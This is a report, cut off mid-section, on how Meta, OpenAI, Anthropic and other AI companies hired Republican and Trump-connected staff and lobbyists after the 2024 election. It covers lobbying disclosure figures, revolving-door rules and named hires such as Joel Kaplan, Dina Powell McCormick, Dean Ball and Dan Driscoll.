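# Republican and Trump-connected hires at AI companies after the 2024 election

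## What AI companies needed from the second Trump administration, and the lobbying firms they retained

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 and returned to office in January 2025. Over the next two years, the leading American AI companies promoted Republicans to run government relations, recruited people who had worked for Trump, and paid lobbying firms close to him. The companies include Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of AI runs on. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud computing as well as AI, already had large Washington offices when Trump won.

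Businesses adjust whenever the White House changes party, but this time the biggest technology companies also needed more from Washington than ever before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). Most of what they needed depended on five federal powers.

One thing AI companies needed was preemption, the power to override state laws with a federal rule. States were writing their own AI laws, and Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) lists preemption among the dominant lobbying subjects of 2025. Congress considered a preemption clause for the tax and spending law that Republicans passed that July, but left it out. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot void state laws by executive order, so *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech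 Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, an advocacy group that campaigns against the influence of large technology companies, overstates the order's effect when it describes it as a moratorium on AI regulation.

Export controls, the federal limits on selling advanced technology abroad, determine whether Nvidia can sell its AI chips in China. The administration approved such sales in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner noted alongside Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

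The government is also a customer. *AI: The Washington Report*, from the law firm Mintz (2026), put federal funding for the Genesis Mission, a program to build AI into government-backed science, at more than $5 billion across at least 15 agencies. Procurement decisions can also hurt a company. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. Data centers and the power lines that supply them often need federal permits, and Congress was negotiating an overhaul of permitting at the end of 2025. The new administration also inherited antitrust suits against Google, Meta and Amazon, and its appointees would decide how hard to press them.

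### Four kinds of hire

Reports that an AI company has "hired Republicans" may refer to any of four arrangements. A policy chief runs the company's dealings with government, through staff, outside lobbyists and executives, and has a say in what the company asks for. A board member or senior executive has authority over the business itself and may never lobby anyone; any political value comes from whom that person knows. A former official in a specialist job, such as selling software to civilian agencies, knows how an agency buys or regulates. An outside lobbying firm sells its contacts to many clients at once, and a client can drop it at short notice.

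Companies usually announce their policy chiefs and directors, giving a job title and a flattering reason for the hire. Specialists tend to become known through their professional biographies. Outside lobbying firms have to register with Congress, and their filings list dates, fees and subjects.

Here, "Trump-connected" describes people who served in a Trump administration, campaign or transition, or who have documented personal or business ties to Trump or his circle. Many Republicans in Washington have no such history. Google's most senior lobbyist, for example, came from the Senate. In January 2026 the company chose John Connell, chief of staff to Senator Todd Young of Indiana, to lead government affairs for the United States and Canada, according to Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role* (2026). He replaced Mark Isakowitz, who held the job from 2019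 to 2025 and then became chief of staff to another Republican senator, Dave McCormick. Connell's appointment is weak evidence of a turn toward Trump, because Google had a Republican in the post throughout the Biden presidency.

### What lobbying disclosures record

Most of the hard evidence comes from the quarterly reports that companies and lobbying firms must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Each report lists a total sum, the bills and subjects lobbied on, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the name of each lobbyist, with any relevant government posts that person has held. It does not name the officials contacted. It also does not divide the money by subject, so every published total for "AI lobbying" depends on how an analyst chose to allocate it. Bloomberg Government's total for 2025 was almost $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.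 The tracking site congress.wiki splits each filing evenly among the subjects listed, regardless of how the lobbyists spent their time.

The sums are estimates, so small differences between companies mean little. The U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for Amazon's last quarter of 2025, which shows $4.59 million, calls for a good-faith figure rounded to the nearest $10,000. A for-profit company may also choose between two accounting methods, one using the lobbying law's definitions and the other using the tax code's.

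The larger gap is in who the filings name. The law treats an employee as a lobbyist only if he or she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of working time on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who dines with the president, or a director who calls a cabinet secretary, will normally fall far below that threshold and not be named. Two of the four kinds of hire, the senior executive or director and the specialist, can therefore be politically useful without appearing in the filings.

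Companies' lobbying disclosures can omit even the cost of executives' lobbying. Google spent more than $21 million on lobbying in 2018, the most of any American corporation, and its reported total fell by two-thirds in two years, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*. Google had dismissed several outside firms, which explains part of the drop. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025), the watchdog's summary of the same research, attributes another part to a legal strategy that removed executives' lobbying from the company's disclosures. The quarterly spending reports also exclude gifts. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft all pledged money for Trump's White House ballroom, according to DeepLearning.AI's survey *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

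### The rules on former officials

Federal criminal law limits what people may do after leaving government. Former officials may never contact the government on another party's behalf about a specific matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit, in which they had a substantial personal role. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials must also wait one year before lobbying their old agency on any subject, and the most senior must wait two. Because these rules restrict contact, a former official can still take the job and, in most cases, advise new colleagues on whom to approach and how.

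Presidents have usually added an ethics pledge to the statute. Trump's first-term pledge included a five-year lobbying ban for departing appointees, which he canceled as he left office in 2021. Joe Biden's pledge barred appointees for two years from matters involving former clients or subjects they had lobbied on, and restricted lobbying after they left. Trump rescinded it on his first day back, ProPublica reported. He had promised during the campaign to stop federal workers from joining companies they regulated, but by February 2026 he had issued no new pledge, according to *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse* (Headley, 2026).

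For anyone who left the first Trump administration by January 2021, every time-limited restriction in the statute had expired before the 2024 election, so AI companies could immediately put them to work on almost anything. Officials who leave the second administration still face the statutory waiting periods, but no additional restrictions from a presidential pledge. Lobbyists have also moved into government. Headley cites a list from the Campaign Legal Center, a group that tracks money in politics, of 21 former lobbyists in senior posts at agencies that oversee issues relevant to their old clients.

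### The firms that Google, Microsoft and Amazon retained

Ballard Partners, founded by Brian Ballard, reported more than $59 million in federal lobbying revenue from over 300 clients in the first nine months of 2025, overtaking every competitor. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Aligned Ballard Takes Over as Revenue Leader on K Street* (2025) describes the firm as having close ties to the administration and quotes its founder comparing the Republican return to power to a spigot turning on. The firm's federal revenue more than quadrupled for the full year, according to *Ballard Partners Led In Lobbying Earnings As Trump Returned* (Knezevich, 2026).

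Amazon was a Ballard client, but the documented work predates the election, so Amazon evidently did not hire the firm in response to Trump's victory. An April 2024 filing in ProPublica's lobbying database shows a fee of $60,000 for the first quarter of that year, for work on surface transportation, including autonomous and electric vehicles. Pam Bondi, who had advised the White House counsel's office during Trump's first term and whom Trump later made attorney general, is among the listed lobbyists, but the listing does not show how much work she did on the account. The fee was not large for a company whose federal lobbying spending averaged more than $4 million a quarter in 2025.

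The later engagements on record concern legislation. Amazon retained PhronesisDC to lobby on corporate tax, including the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending law of July 2025. That work totals $240,000 over five filings, according to congress.wiki. *Google hires firm to lobby on permitting* (Cama, 2025) reports that Google signed Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid in December 2025 to lobby on permitting reform. The team includes David Peluso, former chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former Republican congresswoman from Washington State. Like Connell, Peluso has a background with congressional Republicans, which suits lobbying on legislation.

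According to the data service Quiver Quantitative (2026), Microsoft's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 covers government procurement, cloud computing, cybersecurity, surveillance law and trade. Amazon's report for the same quarter, also available through Quiver Quantitative, includes drones, air cargo, and cloud computing provisions in the intelligence and defense bills. Much of this is ordinary business for a large federal supplier, and the companies would have needed lobbyists for it under either party.

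Other AI companies have more direct links to Trump-connected lobbyists. Anthropic has paid Ballard. Bill McGinley, who was cabinet secretary in Trump's first White House, has worked for Meta. Still, a firm's client list is weak evidence of loyalty. Issue One's *Reeling from Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked at private firms that represented two or more of the six companies.

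### What the companies spent

The annual totals below come mainly from Issue One, and the approximate 2024 figures are calculated from its percentage changes. Amazon's 2025 total comes from its own *2025 Political Engagement Statement*. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Quiver Quantitative's restatements. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, gives the half-year totals for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's third-quarter figure of $5.9 million comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

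Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, with months covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.29 | 19.0 (January–September) |
| Amazon | slightly above 2025 | 17.73 | 8.7 (January–June) |
| Alphabet | about 14.8 | 16.62 | Google's own report only: 6.5 (January–June) |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 (January–June) |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.25 (April–June) |
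| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 2.99 | 2.22 (January–June) |
| Anthropic | – | below 3.53 | 3.53 (January–June) |

Alphabet's annual totals cover more than Google's quarterly report does, so the last cell in that row is not comparable with the other two.

After Trump's return, lobbying spending rose at some companies and fell at others. Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024. Meta set a record in 2025, but its spending in the third quarter of 2026 was barely above the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives for the same quarter a year earlier. Spending grew steeply at companies with little previous presence in Washington. Nvidia's rose almost eightfold in a year. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on export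 controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among other subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun federal lobbying in 2023, under Biden, and some of this rise would probably have come under any president.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year before, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Its count is broader than the table's. The growth rate it gives implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. Separate filings by outside firms may account for the difference. The article also cites a tally of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, which gives companies a reason to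 lobby whoever holds the White House.

### Former Biden officials at the same companies

AI companies were also recruiting Democrats in the same period. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence over the executive branch, published a tracker in August 2026 that listed 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry. Within days the count had passed 100. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) attributed 22 of them to OpenAI, 14 to Anthropic and nine to Meta.

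Many of the people it names hold specialist jobs. At OpenAI, Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, heads national security partnerships with the government, and Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council, works on national security policy. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. OpenAI's lobbyists also include Jessica Schumer, the daughter of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Yauch-Lewis (2026) criticized her hiring in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us*, also written for the Revolving Door Project.

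The group interprets the pattern as companies hedging in case a Democratic administration returns. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) explains that researchers searched for former Biden officials at AI companies and on their boards, and defined the industry broadly enough to include consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms. These choices favor a high total, though they affect the counts for individual companies less. Timing also matters, because a whole administration's appointees needed new jobs in January 2025, while many of Trump's people were going into government. The tracker counts only Biden officials, so it cannot show which party's former officials the companies preferred.

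## Meta: Joel Kaplan, Dana White, Dina Powell McCormick and C.J. Mahoney

Meta had a bad relationship with Trump going into his second term. It had suspended his Facebook and Instagram accounts after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and restored them in early 2023. Trump had sued over the suspension and threatened to jail Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. Zuckerberg congratulated Trump after the November 2024 election and went to dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Meta's personnel changes began in January.

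### A new policy chief and a new director

On January 2, 2025, eighteen days before the inauguration, Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) first reported that Kaplan would replace Nick Clegg. Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, had joined in 2018 to run policy and lobbying, and was still defending the policing of online speech in September 2024. Kaplan, his deputy, had argued internally that restrictions on political speech would mostly silence conservatives.

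Kaplan had been deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House, which made him more a Republican choice than a Trump-connected one. He joined Facebook in 2011 and built its US policy team from scratch, according to *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026). Meta already had a former Trump official as general counsel, Jennifer Newstead, who had been the top legal adviser in Trump's State Department before she joined in 2019. Kevin Martin, whom Bush had appointed to the Federal Communications Commission, moved up to vice president of global public policy around the time of Kaplan's promotion.

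Zuckerberg publicly explained the choice of Kaplan by citing his "deep experience and insight" in policy work. Semafor called Kaplan "the right man for the moment" and argued that chief executives wanted things from the new administration and feared its retribution.

Within a week, Meta also put Dana White on its board. White, a friend of Trump, runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company. If Meta used him for political purposes, it would be hard to document, because lobbying disclosures rarely cover directors.

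According to Built In's *Meta Is Spending Millions to Bend America's AI Policy to Its Will*, Zuckerberg next announced in a video that Meta would replace independent fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system modeled on Elon Musk's X. Trump praised the decision, and Meta then told employees it was ending its diversity programs. In an August 2026 letter to Zuckerberg, members of Congress said the fact-checking program had worked with more than 90 organizations (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They objected that Meta had withdrawn the safeguard from American users while reportedly keeping it in other countries.

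Kaplan presented the new policy on the Fox News morning show *Fox & Friends*. According to *How Fox News learned to love Meta* (Ecarma, 2026), he said the company had lost its way during the Biden years and blamed government pressure to remove posts about vaccines and COVID-19. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay about $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit, including $22 million for his presidential library. The blog emptywheel, quoting the Wall Street Journal's report, called the suit frivolous.

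Trump's threats gave Zuckerberg a reason to make all these moves, and the timing of the moves suggests a common purpose. But Kaplan had opposed speech restrictions long before Trump won, so the election may have strengthened his side of an old internal argument. *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta* (Newton, 2026) gives him a leading role in pushing Meta to the right. That would make his promotion one cause of the content changes as well as a signal to Washington.

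### Dina Powell McCormick

In April 2025, Meta elected Dina Powell McCormick to its board along with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Fortune (2025) linked her appointment to Zuckerberg's growing presence in Washington, where he had reportedly just bought a house. Powell McCormick had worked in the White House and the State Department under George W. Bush, and in 2017 Trump made her deputy national security adviser for strategy. She was close to Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner and helped plan the president's first foreign trip, to the Middle East. She left government in 2018. Most of her career has been in finance, including 16 years at Goldman Sachs.

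Powell McCormick gave up the board seat in December 2025, and on January 12, 2026, Zuckerberg named her president and vice chairman. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dina Powell McCormick, former Trump official and Dave McCormick's wife* (2026), he said in his announcement that she would be involved in all of Meta's work, focusing particularly on partnerships with "governments and sovereigns" to build and finance its AI infrastructure. Bankers use "sovereigns" to mean states and the funds they control.

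The financing job is large. Zuckerberg had pledged to spend $600 billion on infrastructure over several years, and Meta had already sought tens of billions from outside investors, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. At Goldman, Powell McCormick had led the business that served sovereign investors. By spring, Meta expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026, with the upper figure equal to about 55 percent of its estimated revenue, according to *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick to help sell its vision* (Austin, 2026). Powell McCormick co-leads Meta Compute, the division in charge of the construction, and spends most of her time at headquarters in California. Given these plans, Meta might have hired her under a Democratic president too.

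She also does political work. In April 2026 she co-hosted a lunch for Meta in Washington. The guests included Kellyanne Conway, a Republican political consultant; Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary; and John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania whom she calls a dear friend. The same month she attended a White House education event with Melania Trump and Queen Camilla, where students used Meta headsets. Austin considers her connections part of her value to the company.

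Trump called Powell McCormick's appointment "a great choice by Mark Z!!!" on Truth Social and said she had served his administration "with strength and distinction". Washington Examiner's *GOP celebrates 'Trump ally' at head of Meta* reported that Trump adviser Jason Miller had never expected to see a Trump ally as president of Meta, and that Donald Trump Jr. was pleased to have "someone over there who is conservative". Meta would not tell Reuters whether it had promoted her to win Trump's favor, but pointed to her role in expanding its capacity for long-term investment, according to Daily Kos' *Zuckerberg kisses up to Trump by tapping insider for cushy gig*.

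Powell McCormick is married to Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania who works on AI policy. In July 2025 he convened a summit in Pittsburgh where companies announced billions of dollars in projects for the state. He also sits on the Senate Banking Committee and its subcommittee on digital assets, which oversees cryptocurrency. Meta had abandoned its cryptocurrency business in 2022 but was reportedly considering a return. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked how he would handle potential conflicts of interest, a spokesperson said that he would "continue to comply with all U.S. Senate ethics rules" but did not promise that he would stay out of votes or inquiries affecting Meta. His office also had a close link to Google through his chief of staff, Mark Isakowitz, a former Google lobbyist.

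### C.J. Mahoney and Bill McGinley

Earlier in January 2026, Meta had hired Curtis Joseph (C.J.) Mahoney from Microsoft, where he was a senior lawyer, as chief legal officer. As deputy US trade representative in Trump's first term, he played a major part in renegotiating the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, according to *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* (Rudl, 2026). His predecessor, Newstead, was also a lawyer in the first Trump administration. Daily Kos, a partisan Democratic site, wrongly describes her as a former Biden official, which makes the change look like a turn toward Trump. Unlike Newstead, Mahoney brought expertise in trade negotiations when Meta was facing foreign regulators.

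Seven months earlier, Meta had also hired an outside lobbyist, Bill McGinley, to work on trade. McGinley was cabinet secretary in Trump's first White House, the aide who coordinates with the heads of departments, and later the top lawyer for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. McGinley LLC's *Lobbying Registration* for Meta took effect on June 4, 2025, and lists only one subject, technology issues in international trade negotiations. It includes his White House posts but not his work for DOGE.

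Meta paid him $120,000 for the second half of 2025. He reported contacts with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026). The filings support the claim that Meta paid a former Trump aide to raise trade questions with the parts of government that handle them, but they do not record what he asked for. The article goes further, treating the hire as a sign of an "increasingly cozy relationship" between Meta and Trump. His fee was less than 0.5% of Meta's lobbying spending for the year.

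In the first quarter of 2026, his assignment widened to include preemption of state AI laws, energy for data centers and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on protecting minors online. McGinley LLC (2026) reported $90,000 from Meta for that quarter, 50% more than the average for the previous two. He contacted the Senate and the White House science office as well as the earlier agencies. The second-quarter report, also from McGinley LLC (2026), shows the same fee and again includes preemption and energy, but the only bodies it lists are the Executive Office of the President and the Treasury.

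Besides McGinley, Meta brought in Mehlman Consulting two weeks before its antitrust trial opened in April 2025. It was the company's first new lobbying firm in nearly two years. Moore (2025) describes the firm as bipartisan and says the team includes four former senior Republican congressional aides and a former liaison between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress.

### Did the hires win favor?

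Critics have said that the hires, or at least Meta's courtship of Trump as a whole, won the company favors. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta marketing director who has sued the company, argues in *Sweet Baby Ray's! Are the Tech Bros Cooked?* (2026) that technology leaders paid for access to Trump and "got the favors they wanted". Her claim covers both Trump's goodwill and government decisions, and the evidence for goodwill is much stronger.

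Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with jail, but by January 2026 he was praising Zuckerberg's choice of executives. That September, the White House announced a pact with the AI industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. This is impressive access, but it was Zuckerberg's own, and he had dined with Trump before any of these appointments. Trump had also praised the end of fact-checking before Powell McCormick joined the board. The settlement, the content changes and Meta's pledge toward the White House ballroom could each have helped, and there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the hires.

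Government decisions are easier to check. Meta wanted three things in particular.

The first was an end to the FTC's antitrust case, which sought to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency had sued in 2020, during Trump's first term, and his second-term appointees took the case to trial anyway. By then Kaplan was running policy, White was on the board, and Powell McCormick had just joined it. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved that the company still held a monopoly. The administration could have done Meta a favor by settling the case or accepting the loss, but the FTC appealed, and the appeal was still on Austin's list of the company's legal battles in May 2026.

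Meta also wanted help against European regulators. *The MAGAfication of Mark Zuckerberg*, a critic's essay in Disconnect, infers that Zuckerberg hoped to use American power to make other countries back off. McGinley's work on trade negotiations is consistent with that. The European Commission nevertheless fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the EU's digital competition law. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The threat served the interests of Google, Apple and Amazon as well as Meta, so it is weak evidence that anyone on Meta's payroll influenced Trump.

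Meta got part of what it wanted on preemption. Trump issued an executive order in December 2025, but Congress did not pass a law. Meta was still paying McGinley to lobby on preemption in the spring of 2026, so the order evidently had not settled the matter. OpenAI, Google and others also stood to gain from preemption.

Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) said in January that Meta "largely benefits" under Trump but still had plenty of battles to fight. Many of those battles were outside the president's control. In 2026 the company lost a landmark verdict over young people's addiction to social media, and in August it settled claims about teenagers' safety with 52 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties. Mahoney led those negotiations, which had little to do with his ties to Trump.

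### Autumn 2026

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that Kaplan would leave the following year, according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*. Zuckerberg praised him as "a strong advocate for our policies, and a friend", and gave no political reason for the departure. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, reported the departure alongside forecasts of a Democratic wave that would bring more scrutiny of large technology companies. The timing fits a political explanation, but 15 years is also a long time in such a job, and Kaplan agreed to stay into 2027 for the transition.

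Kaplan's duties go to Powell McCormick, who adds external affairs to her portfolio, and Mahoney, who adds policy. Two former Trump officials are thus replacing a Bush Republican at the top, although Allen presents the transition as the work of executives from both parties. The most senior Democrat named in the plan is Brian Rice, a former John Kerry aide whom Meta promoted earlier in 2026 to head US government affairs.

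Axios reported on the wider team on October 31, and *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed its seven members the next day. Three are Democrats: Rice; Michael Hacker, a longtime aide to Representative Jim Clyburn; and Nick Schmit, who worked for Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Three have worked for Trump: Mahoney; Josh Raffel, a former White House official; and Pat Trueman, a senior official on the 2024 campaign. The seventh, Tucker Bounds, was a spokesman for John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign and has no comparable tie to Trump.

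At least two of the seven people the headline presents as new recruits already worked at Meta. Mahoney had been there since January, and Bounds had worked there for more than a dozen years before he became head of communications in September. Hacker, who came from TikTok, and Raffel are vice presidents for "compute initiatives", while Trueman works in the Washington lobbying office. Meta needs local and state approval for its data centers, and opposition to them was a campaign issue in 2026, so it makes practical sense to have a Democrat and a Republican in matching infrastructure jobs. Rudl considers the team only slightly more bipartisan than before.

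Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Republicans then lost heavily. In January 2025, Talking Points Memo had predicted that Zuckerberg's changes would look worse over time because he was betting too much on a lame-duck president in a divided country.

The Wall Street Journal's *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* (2026), which the Hindustan Times carried on December 3, credits Powell McCormick with helping Zuckerberg win the president's favor. It adds that Meta now faces a Congress wary of AI. Only Congress can pass the preemption law Meta has been seeking, and Trump's goodwill will likely count for less there than it did before the midterms.

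## OpenAI and Anthropic: recruiting from the Trump administration

OpenAI kept its policy operation under Chris Lehane, a Democrat who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and joined the company in 2024. It hired people from the Trump administration for other jobs, whereas Meta put two former Trump officials in charge of its policy operation.

### OpenAI's message and its policy team

OpenAI's requests to Washington changed more than the people making them. In 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, urged senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI also supported the preemption clause that Congress left out of that year's tax law. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*,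 OpenAI argued that a hodgepodge of state laws would stifle innovation.

Altman had criticized Trump for years, but he moved closer to the president in mid-2025. Less than a month after Elon Musk broke with Trump, Altman had a long private meeting with the president at Trump's New Jersey golf course. Trump then introduced him to top donors as "a very brilliant man", according to Jacobs in *Sam Altman steps into political power vacuum after Musk breaks with Trump*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that Altman was also giving money to Republicans in Congress, including Brett Guthrie, the House committee chair who had promised to keep working on preemption. Altman still courted some Democrats, and reportedly hosted a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that March. All of this came at least a year before OpenAI's best-known hires from the administration, so those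 hires cannot explain how Altman got access to Trump.

When Congress failed to act, Lehane adopted a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that together become a national standard in practice. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York. The Revolving Door Project says the company is still pushing aggressively for federal preemption. The two campaigns are compatible, since either could spare OpenAI from following dozens of different laws.

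Lehane's team grew during 2026. In January, Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy. She had been chief of staff to Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, and a policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). In April, OpenAI recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) compares OpenAI's lobbying operation to a political campaign. It connects the hiring to fights over data centers and energy, and notes that the company was also dealing with a Trump administration blueprint for regulating AI.

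### Dean Ball and Thomas Lind

Dean Ball was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He worked there on the AI Action Plan, which Trump announced in July 2025. The Revolving Door Project identifies him as the plan's primary drafter in its critical profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that Ball would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, from July 6. He reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The team studies the risks of the most advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society should relate to one another, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). This work is closer to research and strategy than to lobbying, although its conclusions could shape what OpenAI lobbies for.

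Ball explained his move in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), calling the leading AI lab "a new kind of institution under the sun" and saying he wanted to help shape it. Kwon praised his thinking about risk and governance. Dina put more weight on OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, and presented the hiring of Ball and of Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher whom OpenAI had just taken from Google, as preparation for the sale. A company about to list its shares has good reason to want someone who understands future regulation, but neither Ball nor Kwon mentioned the listing when explaining the move.

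Thirteen days after Ball started at OpenAI, a senior Pentagon official and a key Trump adviser were publicly attacking his views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the criticism could complicate the company's relationship with the government. Ball had written Trump's AI policy, but he also had his own opinions, and officials could now hold OpenAI responsible for them.

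OpenAI hired Thomas Lind, who had been head of policy and senior adviser to Sean Cairncross. As national cyber director, Cairncross advises the president on cybersecurity. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Lind planned to leave, and described his exit as a further loss of technical expertise for the administration. His move to OpenAI was confirmed around the start of October.

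Lind knew an office that had become important to AI companies. In June, Cairncross was holding technical meetings on advanced models while clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the government's response to them. In the second quarter of 2026, the government delayed the rollout of OpenAI's latest model, Axios reported, and the company's lobbying that quarter covered cybersecurity. An official who had watched those decisions from inside the government would be useful to OpenAI even if he never contacted his old colleagues.

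### Dan Driscoll

Dan Driscoll is the most senior of OpenAI's recruits from the administration. He was Army secretary until September 2026 and had earlier advised JD Vance, now vice president. On November 2, the day before the midterm elections, OpenAI named him senior counselor for national security modernization. Carter (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* that the company said the role was new.

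Driscoll's job is to advise OpenAI's partners in government and business on changing policy and strategy so that AI can improve national security. In his statement on the appointment, Altman emphasized work with other countries, and Driscoll mentioned "the United States and our allies" in his own. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that at the Pentagon he had promoted cheap drones and a move from custom-built software to commercial products. OpenAI sells commercial software, so it stands to gain if other defense ministries make the same change.

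Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg that the role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. He also saw it as part of a trend of OpenAI hiring "significant government officials" to improve its relations and business with agencies. Driscoll did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

An Army secretary can shape what the service buys, knows its plans, and has promoted or worked beside many of the people who will choose suppliers. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, wrote in a review of federal limits on former officials that one purpose of the limits is to stop those officials from using personal connections to unduly influence current employees.

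The general rules on former officials bar Driscoll from lobbying his old department until about September 2027, and from ever representing OpenAI on a contract or dispute in which he had a substantial personal role. A 2017 law, which probably covers an Army secretary, also restricts Pentagon lobbying by former top officers and civilians of equivalent rank for up to two years. He can still advise OpenAI's staff or help an allied government plan its use of AI, so he can do the job as announced largely within the rules. The riskiest part is advising "public sector partners", if those include the Army.

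Driscoll may also have less influence at the Pentagon than might be expected from his former title. He left after 18 months, following widely reported tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, including disagreements over promotions and the scale of modernization. While Hegseth runs the department, Driscoll's relationship with Vance could be more useful to OpenAI than his Pentagon ties.

OpenAI's interest in defense also predates Trump's victory. In June 2024 it put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board. Besides Driscoll, OpenAI will have a link to the Army secretary's office through Katrina Mulligan. She leads national security in the company's government business and was previously chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, Joe Biden's Army secretary, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*.

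### Jessica Schumer and the rush to hire Democrats

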